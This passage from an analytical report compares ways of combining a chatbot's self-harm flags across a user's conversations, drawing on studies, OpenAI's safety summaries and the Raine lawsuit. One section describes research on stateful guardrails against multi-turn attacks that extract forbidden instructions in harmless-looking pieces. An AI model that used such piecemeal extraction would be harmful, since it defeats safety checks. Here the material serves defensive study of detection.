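| Written summary | A language model reads a note on earlier chats together with the new chat and sees a risk | A few sentences about the person |

The first four rules use only the scores a detector gives to individual conversations, so they can't pick up any meaning the detector missed.

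### One flag at any time

The simplest rule marks a user as at risk as soon as the detector flags any of their conversations. This rule can catch people who disclose suicidal thoughts once and never mention them again. It also gives a mediocre detector several chances to catch the same user. If a detector catches 60% of risky conversations and a user has three of them, it will catch at least one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), assuming its misses are independent.

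Its false alarms also get several chances. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless conversations. Each one escapes a flag with probability 1 − f, so if the errors are independent, all n of a user's harmless conversations escape with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The judge that Stamatis and colleagues used in the Ash audit wrongly flagged five of 594 harmless conversations, or 0.84%. At that rate, a user with 50 harmless conversations has a 34% chance of at least one false flag. A user with 364, or one a day for 52 weeks, has a 95% chance. With only five errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.9%, so the chance for 50 conversations could be anywhere from 14% to 62%.

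The mark also becomes weaker evidence of risk as a user's history grows. Even if the detector never misses a risky conversation, the mark's LR+ is 1 divided by the chance of a false mark. This is 119 for a user with one conversation, 2.9 for a user with 50 and 1.05 for a user with 364. After a year of daily use, the mark provides almost no evidence of risk, so a company that uses this rule should let the mark expire.

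### Why one person's errors cluster

The detector's errors on one user's chats are correlated, because the same person brings the same habits to every chat. If the detector wrongly flags one of a crime novelist's chapters, it will probably wrongly flag the next.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 15% of conversations from 4% of users, and 0.25% of conversations from everyone else. The average is still 0.84%. (The split is invented, but something like it is plausible.) These are the chances of at least one false flag for a randomly chosen user:

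| Harmless conversations | If errors are independent | If 4% of users attract most errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 15% |
| 364 | 95% | 61% |

For a given average error rate, any variation between people lowers the share of users who ever get a false flag. The total number of false flags stays the same, so the users who do get them get more on average. In this example, 4% of users receive 71% of all false flags, or seven or eight each in 50 conversations.

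Misses also cluster within a user's conversations. A detector that can't interpret the Ash user's colour code will miss it every time, so the 94% in the earlier example is too high for someone who always writes indirectly.

Some evidence suggests that detections cluster within conversations. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 705 conversations and found that after a chatbot's reply triggered a detection, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to trigger the same detection. These figures include both correct and mistaken detections, and they describe chatbots' replies rather than users' messages. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for false self-harm flags across one user's conversations, although any company with such a detector could calculate them.

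### Counting flags

A natural way to reduce false alarms is to require several flags, such as three flagged conversations in a week. This rule catches people whose distress persists, and it would be very precise if errors were independent. In that case, among a million users who each had ten harmless conversations a week, only about 68 would reach three false flags.

With the clustered errors from the example, about 7,200 users would reach the limit. Nearly all would come from the same 4% of users, and many would reach it again a few weeks later. So clustering makes the any-flag rule look better but the count rule about 100 times worse. A developer who tested the detector on unrelated conversations and multiplied the error rates would badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

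A count also gives a passing wish the same weight as a plan with a date, so someone who describes a plan clearly but only once never reaches three. The count also depends on how people divide up their chats. Someone who opens a new chat for every question can reach three in an evening, but a week of messages in one long conversation counts once at most. Counting messages instead avoids this problem but makes heavy users even more likely to trigger an alert.

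### Letting old scores fade

A decaying sum uses the detector's scores instead of only its flags, and gives recent ones more weight:

R = sum of (score × 2^(−age / H))

H is the half-life, the time it takes for a score to lose half its weight. After each conversation, the company can shrink the old total according to the time since the last update and add the new score, so it doesn't need to keep the individual scores.

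The rule can catch a build-up of weak signs, such as those from the woman with the CV and the dog. Suppose a detector gives 0.2 to her remark on the 3rd about being a burden, 0.1 to her questions on the 14th and 0.2 to the farewell letter on the 20th. Her total on the 20th is 0.46 with a half-life of 60 days, 0.29 with a half-life of seven days, and 0.20 with a half-life of one day, which is the same as for the letter alone.

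A long half-life seems better for her, but it also lets harmless scores build up. A daily user whose conversations each score 0.01 would eventually reach a total of 0.87, well above hers. The company could instead use a weighted average, which doesn't grow with use, but then one alarming conversation among hundreds about homework would barely raise the average.

No single half-life fits suicidal thoughts, because a severe desire to die may last an hour or two while ideation also changes more slowly. *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* followed five outpatients for three to six months and found that each person's ideation fluctuated around an average that itself shifted, sometimes suddenly and sometimes over weeks. A sensible design might keep two totals, one with a half-life of hours and one of weeks.

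### Change from a person's own baseline

Comparing people with themselves should help with the novelist, whose scores are always high. The usual tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which engineers developed to notice when a factory process drifts. The system first uses a calm period to learn a user's average daily score and its standard deviation. It then expresses each new day's score as z, the number of standard deviations above that average, and updates a running total C:

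C today = the larger of 0 and (C yesterday + z − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, absorbs ordinary variation. The system raises an alert when C passes a limit, such as 4. If a user's scores jump to two standard deviations above normal and stay there, C grows by 1.5 a day and passes the limit on the third day. If they rise by only one standard deviation, C passes it on the ninth day. Because C can't fall below zero, a cheerful month can't push it so low that a later alert is delayed.

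Psychologists have mostly tested a close relative, a chart of the exponentially weighted moving average. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, use this version:

E today = 0.9 × E yesterday + 0.1 × z

With their settings, the alert limit is about 0.55, and a healthy person gets a false alarm after 370 observations on average. That is roughly one false alarm a year for a patient rated once a day, or about 2,700 a day across a million users scored daily.

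Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tested such charts on 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days served as the baseline. The charts detected a rise in 15 of the 22 people whose depressive symptoms returned and in five of the 19 who stayed well. In ten of the 15, they detected it at least a month before the symptoms returned.

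These results give an LR+ of only 2.6. The PPV was 75%, but more than half of the participants relapsed, which is far above the base rate among chatbot users. The five false alarms were also about as many as would be expected by chance. Smit and Snippe chose limits that give a false alarm after 318 days on average, so about a quarter of healthy people should get one within three months, and 26% did.

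Control charts may work less well on data that people don't report themselves. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) applied the charts to the phone locations of 28 patients over 10,213 days. No single measure reached both 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They also cite earlier work on the same patients in which personal limits did no better than standard clinical cut-offs. Chat messages are closer to self-reports than locations are, but users write them at irregular times and usually about something other than how they feel.

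A baseline chart detects change, which doesn't necessarily mean danger. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* uses the ratings of a participant whose grandmother died on day 45. An alert that week could correctly detect a change but give no information about suicide risk. Accounting for context helps somewhat. In Schreuder and colleagues' simulations, adjusting for weekends and bad events made true alarms come up to 16 daily observations earlier without adding false ones. But a chatbot company would have to infer from the chats which days were bad.

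The most serious weakness is the baseline. Some people may start using a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and the system would then set their baseline at that level. The man who has written for four years that he wants to die would also have a high baseline. The chart would stop raising alerts about him every week, which is an improvement, but it might also miss his first mention of a plan if the detector scores that message only slightly higher than his usual ones.

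### A learned sequence model

Instead of choosing a formula, a developer can train a model on many sequences of conversations and let it learn which patterns matter. The nearest published example works within a single conversation and looks for misuse, such as users who obtain forbidden instructions in harmless-looking pieces. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the problem **Conversational Risk Accumulation**. They define it by three conditions:

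1. The conversation as a whole violates a policy.
2. No single turn, judged alone, scores above the threshold for turns.
3. A score that takes the earlier turns into account does exceed its own threshold.

The case of the woman with the CV and the dog would fit the same pattern if "violates a policy" were replaced with "shows a risk of self-harm" and "turn" with "conversation".

Their framework follows three signals: how far the topic has drifted from the start, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and whether it is refusing less often. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

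risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × decline in refusals

This performed barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

The learned version, CRA-Net, is a small recurrent network. After each turn, it takes in eight numbers, including the three signals and the length of the reply, and updates a memory of 128 numbers. It can learn to give a small drift more weight when disclosure is also rising. Its AUC was 0.993 on 240 test conversations.

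However, Mishra and colleagues had generated those conversations from templates. When they had a language model reword the templates and repeated the whole process, the AUC fell to 0.83. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack stayed at 0.92. But when they left one of five attack types out of the training data and tested on it, this variant's average AUC was only 0.65.

The thresholds carried over to new data even less well than the rankings. With thresholds meant to catch 90% of the synthetic attacks, two versions of CRA-Net flagged 80% and 100% of 1,000 ordinary conversations from a public collection. Mishra and colleagues then raised the second version's threshold until it flagged none of the 1,000, and it still caught every synthetic attack in the test. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same ordinary conversations to set the threshold and to count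 the false alarms. At the threshold set on synthetic data, one version caught only 21% of attacks written by people.

A self-harm model would probably rely on similar shortcuts. In another dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns was enough to get a perfect AUC. If people in distress write to chatbots more often than other users, a model trained on their histories could do well in tests by measuring mostly how much someone writes. Training the model would also require many long histories with reliable labels, which companies mostly lack.

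The framework's most useful idea for self-harm may be its **time-to-detect** measure, because an AUC doesn't show whether an alert comes early enough to help. But the paper describes the measure in two ways, as the number of turns left before the harmful pattern begins and as the number left before the conversation ends. CRA-Net's average of 1.83 turns could therefore mean that the alert comes before the harmful pattern starts, or that it comes near the end of an eight-turn conversation, possibly after the harm. In both cases a larger number means an earlier alert, the opposite of what the name suggests.

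A clearer measure for self-harm across conversations would be the number of hours between the first message that clinicians consider risky and the first alert. Developers would also have to report the share of cases never detected and the false alarm rate, since a system that flags everyone immediately has a perfect time-to-detect. The starting point would be uncertain because clinicians often disagree about where the risk began, as they did in Areias and colleagues' test.

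### A written summary for the next conversation

The last approach carries information between conversations as text instead of numbers. When a conversation ends, a language model checks it for anything relevant to safety. If it finds something, it writes a short note with an expiry date, and the system gives the note to the model that handles the next conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries work this way.

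A note can preserve meaning that a score loses. For example, the note "The user writes 'red' when about to self-harm" would solve the problem of the colour code. A note can also carry an innocent explanation into later conversations, such as "the user is writing a crime novel", which should prevent some of the clustered false alarms. A reviewer can also read the note and check it against the conversation it came from.

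But the model has to choose what to note before the later conversations happen. On the 14th, finding a home for a dog doesn't seem relevant to safety, so the model would probably write no note, and the farewell letter on the 20th would again look harmless. A system that kept the full conversations could reread them, but it would have to store far more data.

A mistake in one note can also lead to later mistakes that seem to confirm it. Suppose a model mistakes a character's farewell for the novelist's own and writes a note that she has expressed a wish to die. With that note as context, the next model classifies an ambiguous sentence as a risk and writes a second note, which records a repeated pattern. The two notes look like independent evidence, but both come from one misreading. A careful system would record which conversation each statement came from and would not count an earlier note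 as a new sign of risk.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Public data on how flags build up over one person's history are very rare. The best-known figures come from the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old mentioned at the beginning. In paragraph 74 of their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died by suicide. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reported the same counts from the original complaint.

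If the counts are right, almost any rule would have raised an alert. The any-flag rule would have raised one at the first flag, or at the first of the 23 if it required 90% confidence. A rule of ten flagged messages a week would very probably have raised one well before April. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, and if he had at most three flags a week until the end of December, about 325 of the 377 came in the next 14 weeks, an average of more than 20 a week. A test for change from his own baseline would also have raised an alert quickly, since 20 flags a week is about 11 standard deviations above an average of 2.5, if flags normally arrive at random.

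A rule based on the share of flagged messages might have missed the rise. His parents allege that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that rate, 20 flagged messages a week would be less than half a percent of the total.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he began using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of his chats that need more context. That statement doesn't mention the flag counts.

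The two accounts conflict on what caused his death, but both imply that the product detected signs of risk many times. The counts are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI needed a better detector for single messages, and are more relevant to whether any system combined the results from different messages.

### The hindsight problem

The counts come from one user, whose flags rose before he died by suicide. They are not enough to tell whether a count rule would reliably identify users who are about to die by suicide, because nobody has published how many users show the same rise and do not die.

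The rule's PPV depends heavily on how many other users show the same rise. At the world suicide rate, about 35,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide in four months. Suppose one in ten of them showed a rise like the one in the complaint. If one in 100,000 of the other users also showed it, the rule would flag about 12,000 people who did not die, and its PPV would be about 23%. If one in 1,000 showed it, the rule would flag 1.2 million of them, and its PPV would be about 0.3%. The Raine counts fit both rates equally well.

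More than half of the 377 flags had a confidence score of 50% or less, so the system was evidently flagging messages on fairly weak evidence. It presumably did the same for other users, which is a reason to expect a lot of false alarms. Anyone who chooses a limit of ten flags a week after reading the complaint has also fitted the rule to that case. A fair test would set the limit first and then apply it to people whose outcomes didn't influence the choice.

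OpenAI could estimate the missing false-positive rate without learning what happened to anyone, by running a fixed rule over the past flags of a random sample of users and counting how many trigger it. Deaths by suicide are so rare that nearly everyone in the sample will have survived, so the share who trigger the rule would almost equal its false-positive rate for predicting death. Reviewers could then read some of those users' histories, with suitable protections, to find out how many were in serious distress and how many were writing fiction.

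## Whether a user's history improves detection

A longer history can clarify an ambiguous message, but it can also bias whoever interprets the message. The most direct evidence from a widely used chatbot is a set of test results that OpenAI published in May 2026, when it announced its safety summaries.

### How safety summaries work

A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. It records facts from earlier conversations that could matter in rare, high-risk situations, and only those involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when the model should write a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The announcement doesn't include the criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether a remark about being a burden would lead to a summary or the user would have to mention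 suicide.

ChatGPT should use a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, so a note about a user's distress last week should not change how it answers a request for a recipe.

Suppose a man writes on Monday that he wants to die. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks an ordinary question whose answer could also help him hurt himself. If ChatGPT has a summary of Monday's chat, it can leave out the dangerous details, suggest something safer or try to calm the situation. OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to improve such replies, and doesn't mention using them to calculate a risk score or alert anyone.

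### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. It measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response and reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

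OpenAI didn't publish the rates of safe responses before and after the update. If the figures are relative gains, 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The later rate can't exceed 100%, so the earlier rate would have been at most 72%, and ChatGPT would have failed at least 28% of the cross-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm before the update. If the figures are percentage points, it would have failed at least 39%. OpenAI built these tests to be hard, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

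The 50% gain was measured within single conversations, so it is not evidence for keeping information between chats. It presumably came from the new policies and training in the same update. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, so training may explain some of the 39% gain too. To isolate the effect of the summaries, OpenAI would have to test the same trained model with and without them.

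OpenAI compared replies with and without summaries in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference. This suggests that summaries don't make replies noticeably worse for most people. But the average would hardly change if replies became much worse for a small group, such as crime novelists whose drafts had led to mistaken summaries.

The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality average could mean that two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, which would suggest only minor inaccuracies, or that five in six scored 5 and one in six scored 1. The difference matters because a false statement in a summary can affect every conversation that uses it. The relevance score doesn't reflect cases where the model should have written a summary and didn't.

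These results are good evidence that ChatGPT now replies more safely in difficult tests, but much weaker evidence about detection. OpenAI didn't report how many users get a summary without being at risk, how many at-risk users never get one, or whether fewer users went on to harm themselves.

### Predicting a first suicidal post

Studies of social media can measure more directly what a longer history adds. In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied a forum run by De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support service for young people. They tried to predict which users would later write about their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, using only their earlier posts.

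Researchers first trained a language model to recognise suicidal posts, using about 2,000 labelled examples. It found 91% of the suicidal posts, and 92% of the posts it flagged were suicidal. They ran it over more than 37,000 forum posts and identified 284 users who had written a suicidal post after at least one other post or reply, and 7,256 users who had written no suicidal post. They then trained a second model, EARLY-SIB, on up to 30 posts and replies from each user. For the 284 users, they removed the first suicidal post and everything after it.

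EARLY-SIB flagged 71% of the users who went on to write a suicidal post, but only 10% of its flags were correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.73, which implies a specificity of about 75% and a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 2.8.

Including a user's history improved detection slightly. Balanced accuracy was 0.65 with only the latest post or reply, rose to about 0.72 with 15 posts or replies, and then levelled off. If sensitivity and specificity were equal at each point, the positive likelihood ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, and the positive predictive value on this forum from about 7% to 9%.

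Older posts may still be useful despite the levelling off. Half of the users had written three or fewer posts and replies, and only about 14% had written 15 or more, so a higher maximum added nothing for most people. The benefit for users with long histories could be larger than average. However, the histories of the 284 users stopped at their first suicidal post while everyone else's continued, so the model may have learned from the length of a history as well as its content.

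Blum and colleagues also estimated how much each post or reply contributed to a prediction. For most users who later wrote a suicidal post, the most influential post or reply was written within the ten days before it, and for 23% it was written less than a day before. This fits the evidence that suicidal thoughts change quickly, but many of these users had written so little that they may have had no older posts for the model to use.

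A model like this would be much less useful on a general chatbot. If it had the same LR+ and were used to predict which ChatGPT users would express suicidal planning in the next week, a flag would raise the estimated probability from 0.15% to about 0.4%. The company could instead wait for the statement and detect it directly, so early prediction helps only if the company can do something useful before the person discloses anything.

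How a model uses a history may matter as much as the history's length. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (2020) compared two models that read people's everyday posts. The model that learned to predict suicide risk directly from the text had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63, while the one that also took account of several known risk factors had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75. This suggests that a system should look for specific things in a user's history, such as signs of depression or isolation, rather than leave a model to find its own patterns.

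### Contests that penalise late alerts

Researchers also compare user-level models in shared tasks, where several teams work on the same data. Blum and colleagues describe a 2021 task at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, that used posts by people who had attempted suicide. An attempt is a better outcome to predict than a later post. But the earlier posts may already contain open statements about suicide, and a model can succeed by detecting those instead of predicting the attempt.

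eRisk, a European series of contests, focuses on early detection of problems such as depression, eating disorders and gambling addiction. Systems read each user's posts in order and decide when to raise an alert. One of its measures, the **early risk detection error**, gives a cost of 1 for each missed case, a smaller fixed cost for each false alarm, and a cost for each correct alert that depends on k, the number of posts the system has read:

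cost of a correct alert = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

The organisers choose o, the number of posts at which the penalty for a late alert reaches one half. The penalty rises sharply around that point. If o is 50, an alert after 45 posts has a penalty below 0.01, while an alert after 55 has a penalty above 0.99, almost the same as for missing the person entirely.

However, the measure counts posts instead of hours, so it is poorly suited to detecting self-harm risk. One person may write 55 messages in an evening and another may take a year, so an alert after 55 messages would come on the same day as the first sign of danger only for the first person.

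### Private messages before a suicide attempt

People probably write more openly in private than on a public forum, so private messages may be a better guide to chat logs. *Can Text Messages Identify Suicide Risk in Real Time?* (Glenn, Nobles and colleagues, 2020) uses 189,478 text messages from 33 people who had attempted suicide, an average of about 5,700 each. The participants dated their attempts and their periods of lower risk, which included times when they had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt. Software scored the messages for sentiment, self-focus and social engagement.

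A study reported by Medical Xpress (2020) compared each person's messages over time and found that anger rose and positive emotion fell more in the days before a suicide attempt than at other times. This is evidence that a person's earlier messages can help show when they are at risk. But the finding is an average across 33 people, all of whom had attempted suicide and had to remember when each period occurred. Most angry weeks don't end in an attempt, and anyone building a detection system would need to know how often they do.

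*Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing* also found that words related to suicide and general risk, in text from screenshots of people's phones, were associated with self-reported ideation and planning. This held both between different people and for the same person at different times.

Treves, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *In their own words*, examined five adolescents who went to hospital because of a suicidal crisis during a six-month study. An app recorded what they typed on their phones, an average of about 21,000 entries each. In the ten days before admission, four used more suicide-related language and more negative language than their own averages. On the day before admission, one used suicide-related language at 11 times their usual level.

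The same signals also appeared at other times, so an alert based on them would have produced false alarms even for these five. The averages covered the whole study, including any months after the hospital stay, and a live system would not have had that later data. The study also has the same hindsight problem as the Raine flag counts, because the researchers selected only people who had been in hospital.

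Two clinicians also read the entries from the last ten days. They identified conflicts with other people and stress at school that the software had missed, mostly because it couldn't use the context of the conversation. This suggests that better reading of recent messages might help more than a longer record. However, the app had only the user's side of a conversation, while a chatbot company has both sides.

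### Counting suicidal language or understanding it

A larger study by many of the same researchers shows why the number of flags in a user's history can be misleading. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than six million entries from two groups of 208 and 257 adolescents. The researchers built a list of suicide-related words, slang and emojis, and tested it on 171,468 entries labelled by people. The list found 86% of the suicide-related entries, but only 57% of its flags were correct.

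Research staff then read all 8,247 flagged entries from the first group. Just over half were about suicide or self-harm. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% were sincere statements about the person's own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. These sincere statements, which would worry a clinician most, made up only about 8% of all flagged entries.

Bloom and colleagues also compared adolescents who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour with those who did not. The table shows how much higher the odds were, for adolescents with such a history, that any given entry fell into each category:

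| Type of entry in the first group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the word list | 1.3 |
| Flagged, and about suicide or self-harm according to staff | 1.9 |
| Sincere, current and about the person's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 3.3 |
| Jokes or exaggeration about suicide | 1.0 |

The raw flags barely distinguished the two groups, and the jokes didn't distinguish them at all. A total of raw flags over months would therefore be mostly noise. Interpreting each message before counting it would make the total more useful. When GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, checked the flagged entries, the odds ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.7. However, only 34% of the entries it labelled as sincere, current and personal really were.

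Some facts are useful even if a user mentions them only once. Of the 99 adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 31 mentioned their own suicidal behaviour at least once, compared with one of the 41 without such a history. A system that remembered such a mention would have one of the facts that clinical models rely on, though for less than a third of the people with a relevant history. These figures relate mentions to past suicidal thoughts or behaviour, however, and Bloom and colleagues stress that nobody knows which types of suicidal language, if any, predict what a person will do in the next days or weeks.

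### When stored information misleads

A stored fact about a user can be wrong from the start. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.3, extract facts about people from their donated chatbot histories. Two researchers checked 244 of these facts and judged 84% to be faithful to the original chats. OpenAI probably uses a newer and more capable model for safety summaries. But if a company's notes had a similar error rate and the errors were independent, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one of a user's five stored facts was wrong.

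A note can also be accurate when the system writes it and misleading later. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called **historical label fixation**, in which a chatbot treats an early, tentative impression as a lasting diagnosis. In the paper's example, a user with a history of anxiety now sleeps little without feeling tired, talks very fast and then crashes. These could be signs of mania, but the chatbot only suggests doing more of what the user already does for anxiety. In a related failure, a chatbot has a record of reassuring someone and plays down symptoms that have since worsened.

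If a man has written for four years that he wants to die, even an accurate note that his suicidal thoughts are long-standing and that he has no plan could lead the system to play down his first mention of a plan.

Xie and colleagues tested models on 108 questions covering health, money, food safety and other subjects. Each question came with a set of stored memories, some correct and some subtly misleading. For three models, they also asked the questions with no memories. These are the shares of unsafe answers in the first round:

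| Model | No memories | With misleading memories | With memories and correction tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 67% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 85% | 66% |

Misleading memories made all three models much less safe. Letting the models rewrite memories that seemed wrong and search the web to check them made them much safer (last column). Gemini became safer than it had been with no memories, although web search may account for some of the improvement. Just telling Gemini to treat its memories critically only reduced unsafe answers to 46%.

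Xie and colleagues made the memories misleading on purpose, and only 12 of the 108 questions concerned mental health, so the results don't estimate how often memory causes harm in real products. But they do support letting a model correct a safety summary when the user's situation changes, instead of only adding new notes to old ones.

### Bad timing after a crisis

Even accurate memories don't guarantee a suitable reply. Min and colleagues studied how a chatbot with memory behaves in the weeks after a crisis. Because putting real people through a crisis would be unethical, they used the donated histories of 22 people to build 1,584 simulated users with different ways of writing. Each simulated user had 60 conversations with a chatbot that stored facts and summaries, much as commercial products do. In two-thirds of the simulations, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal ideation,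 self-harm or anxiety halfway through. They ran 14,256 simulations in all, covering every combination of user, type of crisis and version of the simulation.

A language model then judged whether each piece of advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Advice was premature if, for example, the chatbot urged long-term plans on someone who was still calming down. After a crisis, 7.4% of advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations, matched for topic and stage of recovery. The gap was smaller for suicidal ideation (6.5% against 3.2%) than for self-harm (8.7% against 3.0%). Premature advice was most common, at 18%, when a user came back to the crisis but was making no progress.

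The chatbot gave plainly unhelpful responses in about 2% of conversations, but it more often left out some form of support that clinicians expected. It did so in 59% of conversations when the user had been through a crisis of suicidal ideation and never mentioned it again, and in 31% when the user did bring it up again. The most common omissions were checking how the user was doing and helping to plan the next steps.

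A chatbot that remembers a crisis but waits for the user to mention it loses much of the benefit of remembering. However, some users may not have wanted the chatbot to bring it up. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an unprompted question about a past crisis could feel like an unwelcome reminder, and they don't recommend more intervention by default.

The study also can't show that memory caused these problems, because its main comparisons don't include the same chatbot without memory. Without memory, a chatbot could not have followed up on the crisis in a later conversation, so memory may well have reduced the number of omissions. The results show only that memory wasn't enough to prevent them. They also depend on automated judgements and simulated users, so the researchers couldn't measure any real person's later safety.

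### The missing comparison

To find out whether history improves detection, researchers would need to score the same users twice, once from the current conversation alone and once with their earlier conversations included, and compare both scores with what later happened to those users. Nobody seems to have published such a study of chatbot users. Blum and colleagues came closest by varying the amount of history, but the outcome they measured was a later post on the same forum.

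A company could run this test without withdrawing protection from anyone. If users agreed to let researchers link their chats to their health records, the researchers could run both versions of the detector on past conversations. They should set the thresholds so that both versions flag the same number of people, since otherwise the version with history could find more cases just by raising more alerts. They should also report results for several prediction horizons, because history might improve predictions over a year but not over a day.

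The study would have to be large. At the rates in SAMHSA's survey, about 900 of every 100,000 adults would attempt suicide within a year, although health records would contain only some of those attempts. That might be enough to detect a moderate difference between the two versions. Only about 14 of the same adults would die by suicide, which is far too few to detect such a difference in deaths.

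A smaller study could test detection without waiting for outcomes. Clinicians would read each person's full history and judge whether the person was expressing suicidal thoughts in the latest conversation. Researchers would then compare both versions of the detector with those judgements. Some clinicians should read only the latest conversation, because a long and troubling history could bias them in the same way it biases a model.

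## What a flag leads to, and when it does more good than harm

Even an accurate detector helps people only if the response to its flags helps them. The same flag can lead to anything from a more kindly worded reply to several days in a psychiatric hospital. The table lists the main responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What it can do for someone at risk | What it can cost someone who isn't |
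|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | Shows concern and asks about safety | A patronising answer |
| Crisis resources | Gives the person a number to call | Brief irritation |
| Refusal | Withholds dangerous information | No answer to an ordinary request |
| Human review | Corrects the software's mistakes before anyone acts | A stranger reads private messages |
| Alert to a relative | Brings in someone who can check in person | Embarrassment or conflict at home |
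| Police visit | Reaches someone whom nobody else can reach | Fear, and sometimes physical force |
| Involuntary admission | Provides supervision and treatment | Lost freedom, and perhaps a lost job or home |

A company may ask a relative only to check in, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does, but a frightened relative may call the authorities. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that friends and family had requested about half of them. Officials there approve 84% of requests, police take the person to hospital, and doctors admit 78% of the people they evaluate. If relatives' requests turn out like the rest, roughly two-thirds end in involuntary admission. An estimate of the harm of alerting a relative should therefore include some of the harm of what the relative might do next.

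### The threshold rule

Suppose a response brings an average benefit B to each case and an average harm H to each non-case. If p is the probability that a flagged person is a case, the expected effect of responding is:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when:

p / (1 − p) > H / B

So the odds that the person is a case must be greater than the harm to a non-case divided by the benefit to a case (B). B is an average over all cases, including those whom the response doesn't help. If a phone call prevents one suicide attempt in six, B is a sixth of the value of preventing an attempt.

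A helpline banner does little harm to users who don't need it. Suppose its average benefit to a user who is expressing suicidal planning is 200 times as large as the irritation it causes anyone else (an invented figure). Showing the banner then does more good than harm if the probability that the user is expressing suicidal planning is above about 0.5% (odds of 1 to 200). The detector in the earlier example had a PPV of 16%, meaning that 16% of the users it flagged were expressing suicidal planning, so its flags easily justify a banner. Without a flag, the probability is only 0.15%, which is too low to justify showing the banner to everyone.

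Involuntary admission is coercive, so it needs a narrower definition of a case, such as someone who would otherwise die by suicide within the week. If five unnecessary admissions are acceptable for each one that reaches such a person, as in the earlier hospital example, a flagged user's probability of being a case must be above about 17% (odds of 1 to 5). By the earlier estimate, at most one in 880 users who express planning dies by suicide in the same week. Only 16% of flagged users are expressing planning, so at most about one flagged user in 5,500 would be a case. That probability is about 1,000 times too low to justify admission, although the same flag easily justified a banner.

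This example assumes that admission saves everyone who would otherwise die. If it saved only half of them, B would be half as large and the odds would have to be twice as high. If admission made things worse even for people at risk, B would be negative, and no probability would justify it.

The rule also applies to each person separately, whereas PPV is an average. A flagged group with a PPV of 16% might include some people with a 60% chance of being a case and others with a 1% chance. A company that checks only the average could alert the relatives of people who barely reached the threshold.

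### Mild responses have costs too

Even a mild response has some cost for people who aren't at risk, and a clumsy one can hurt people who are.

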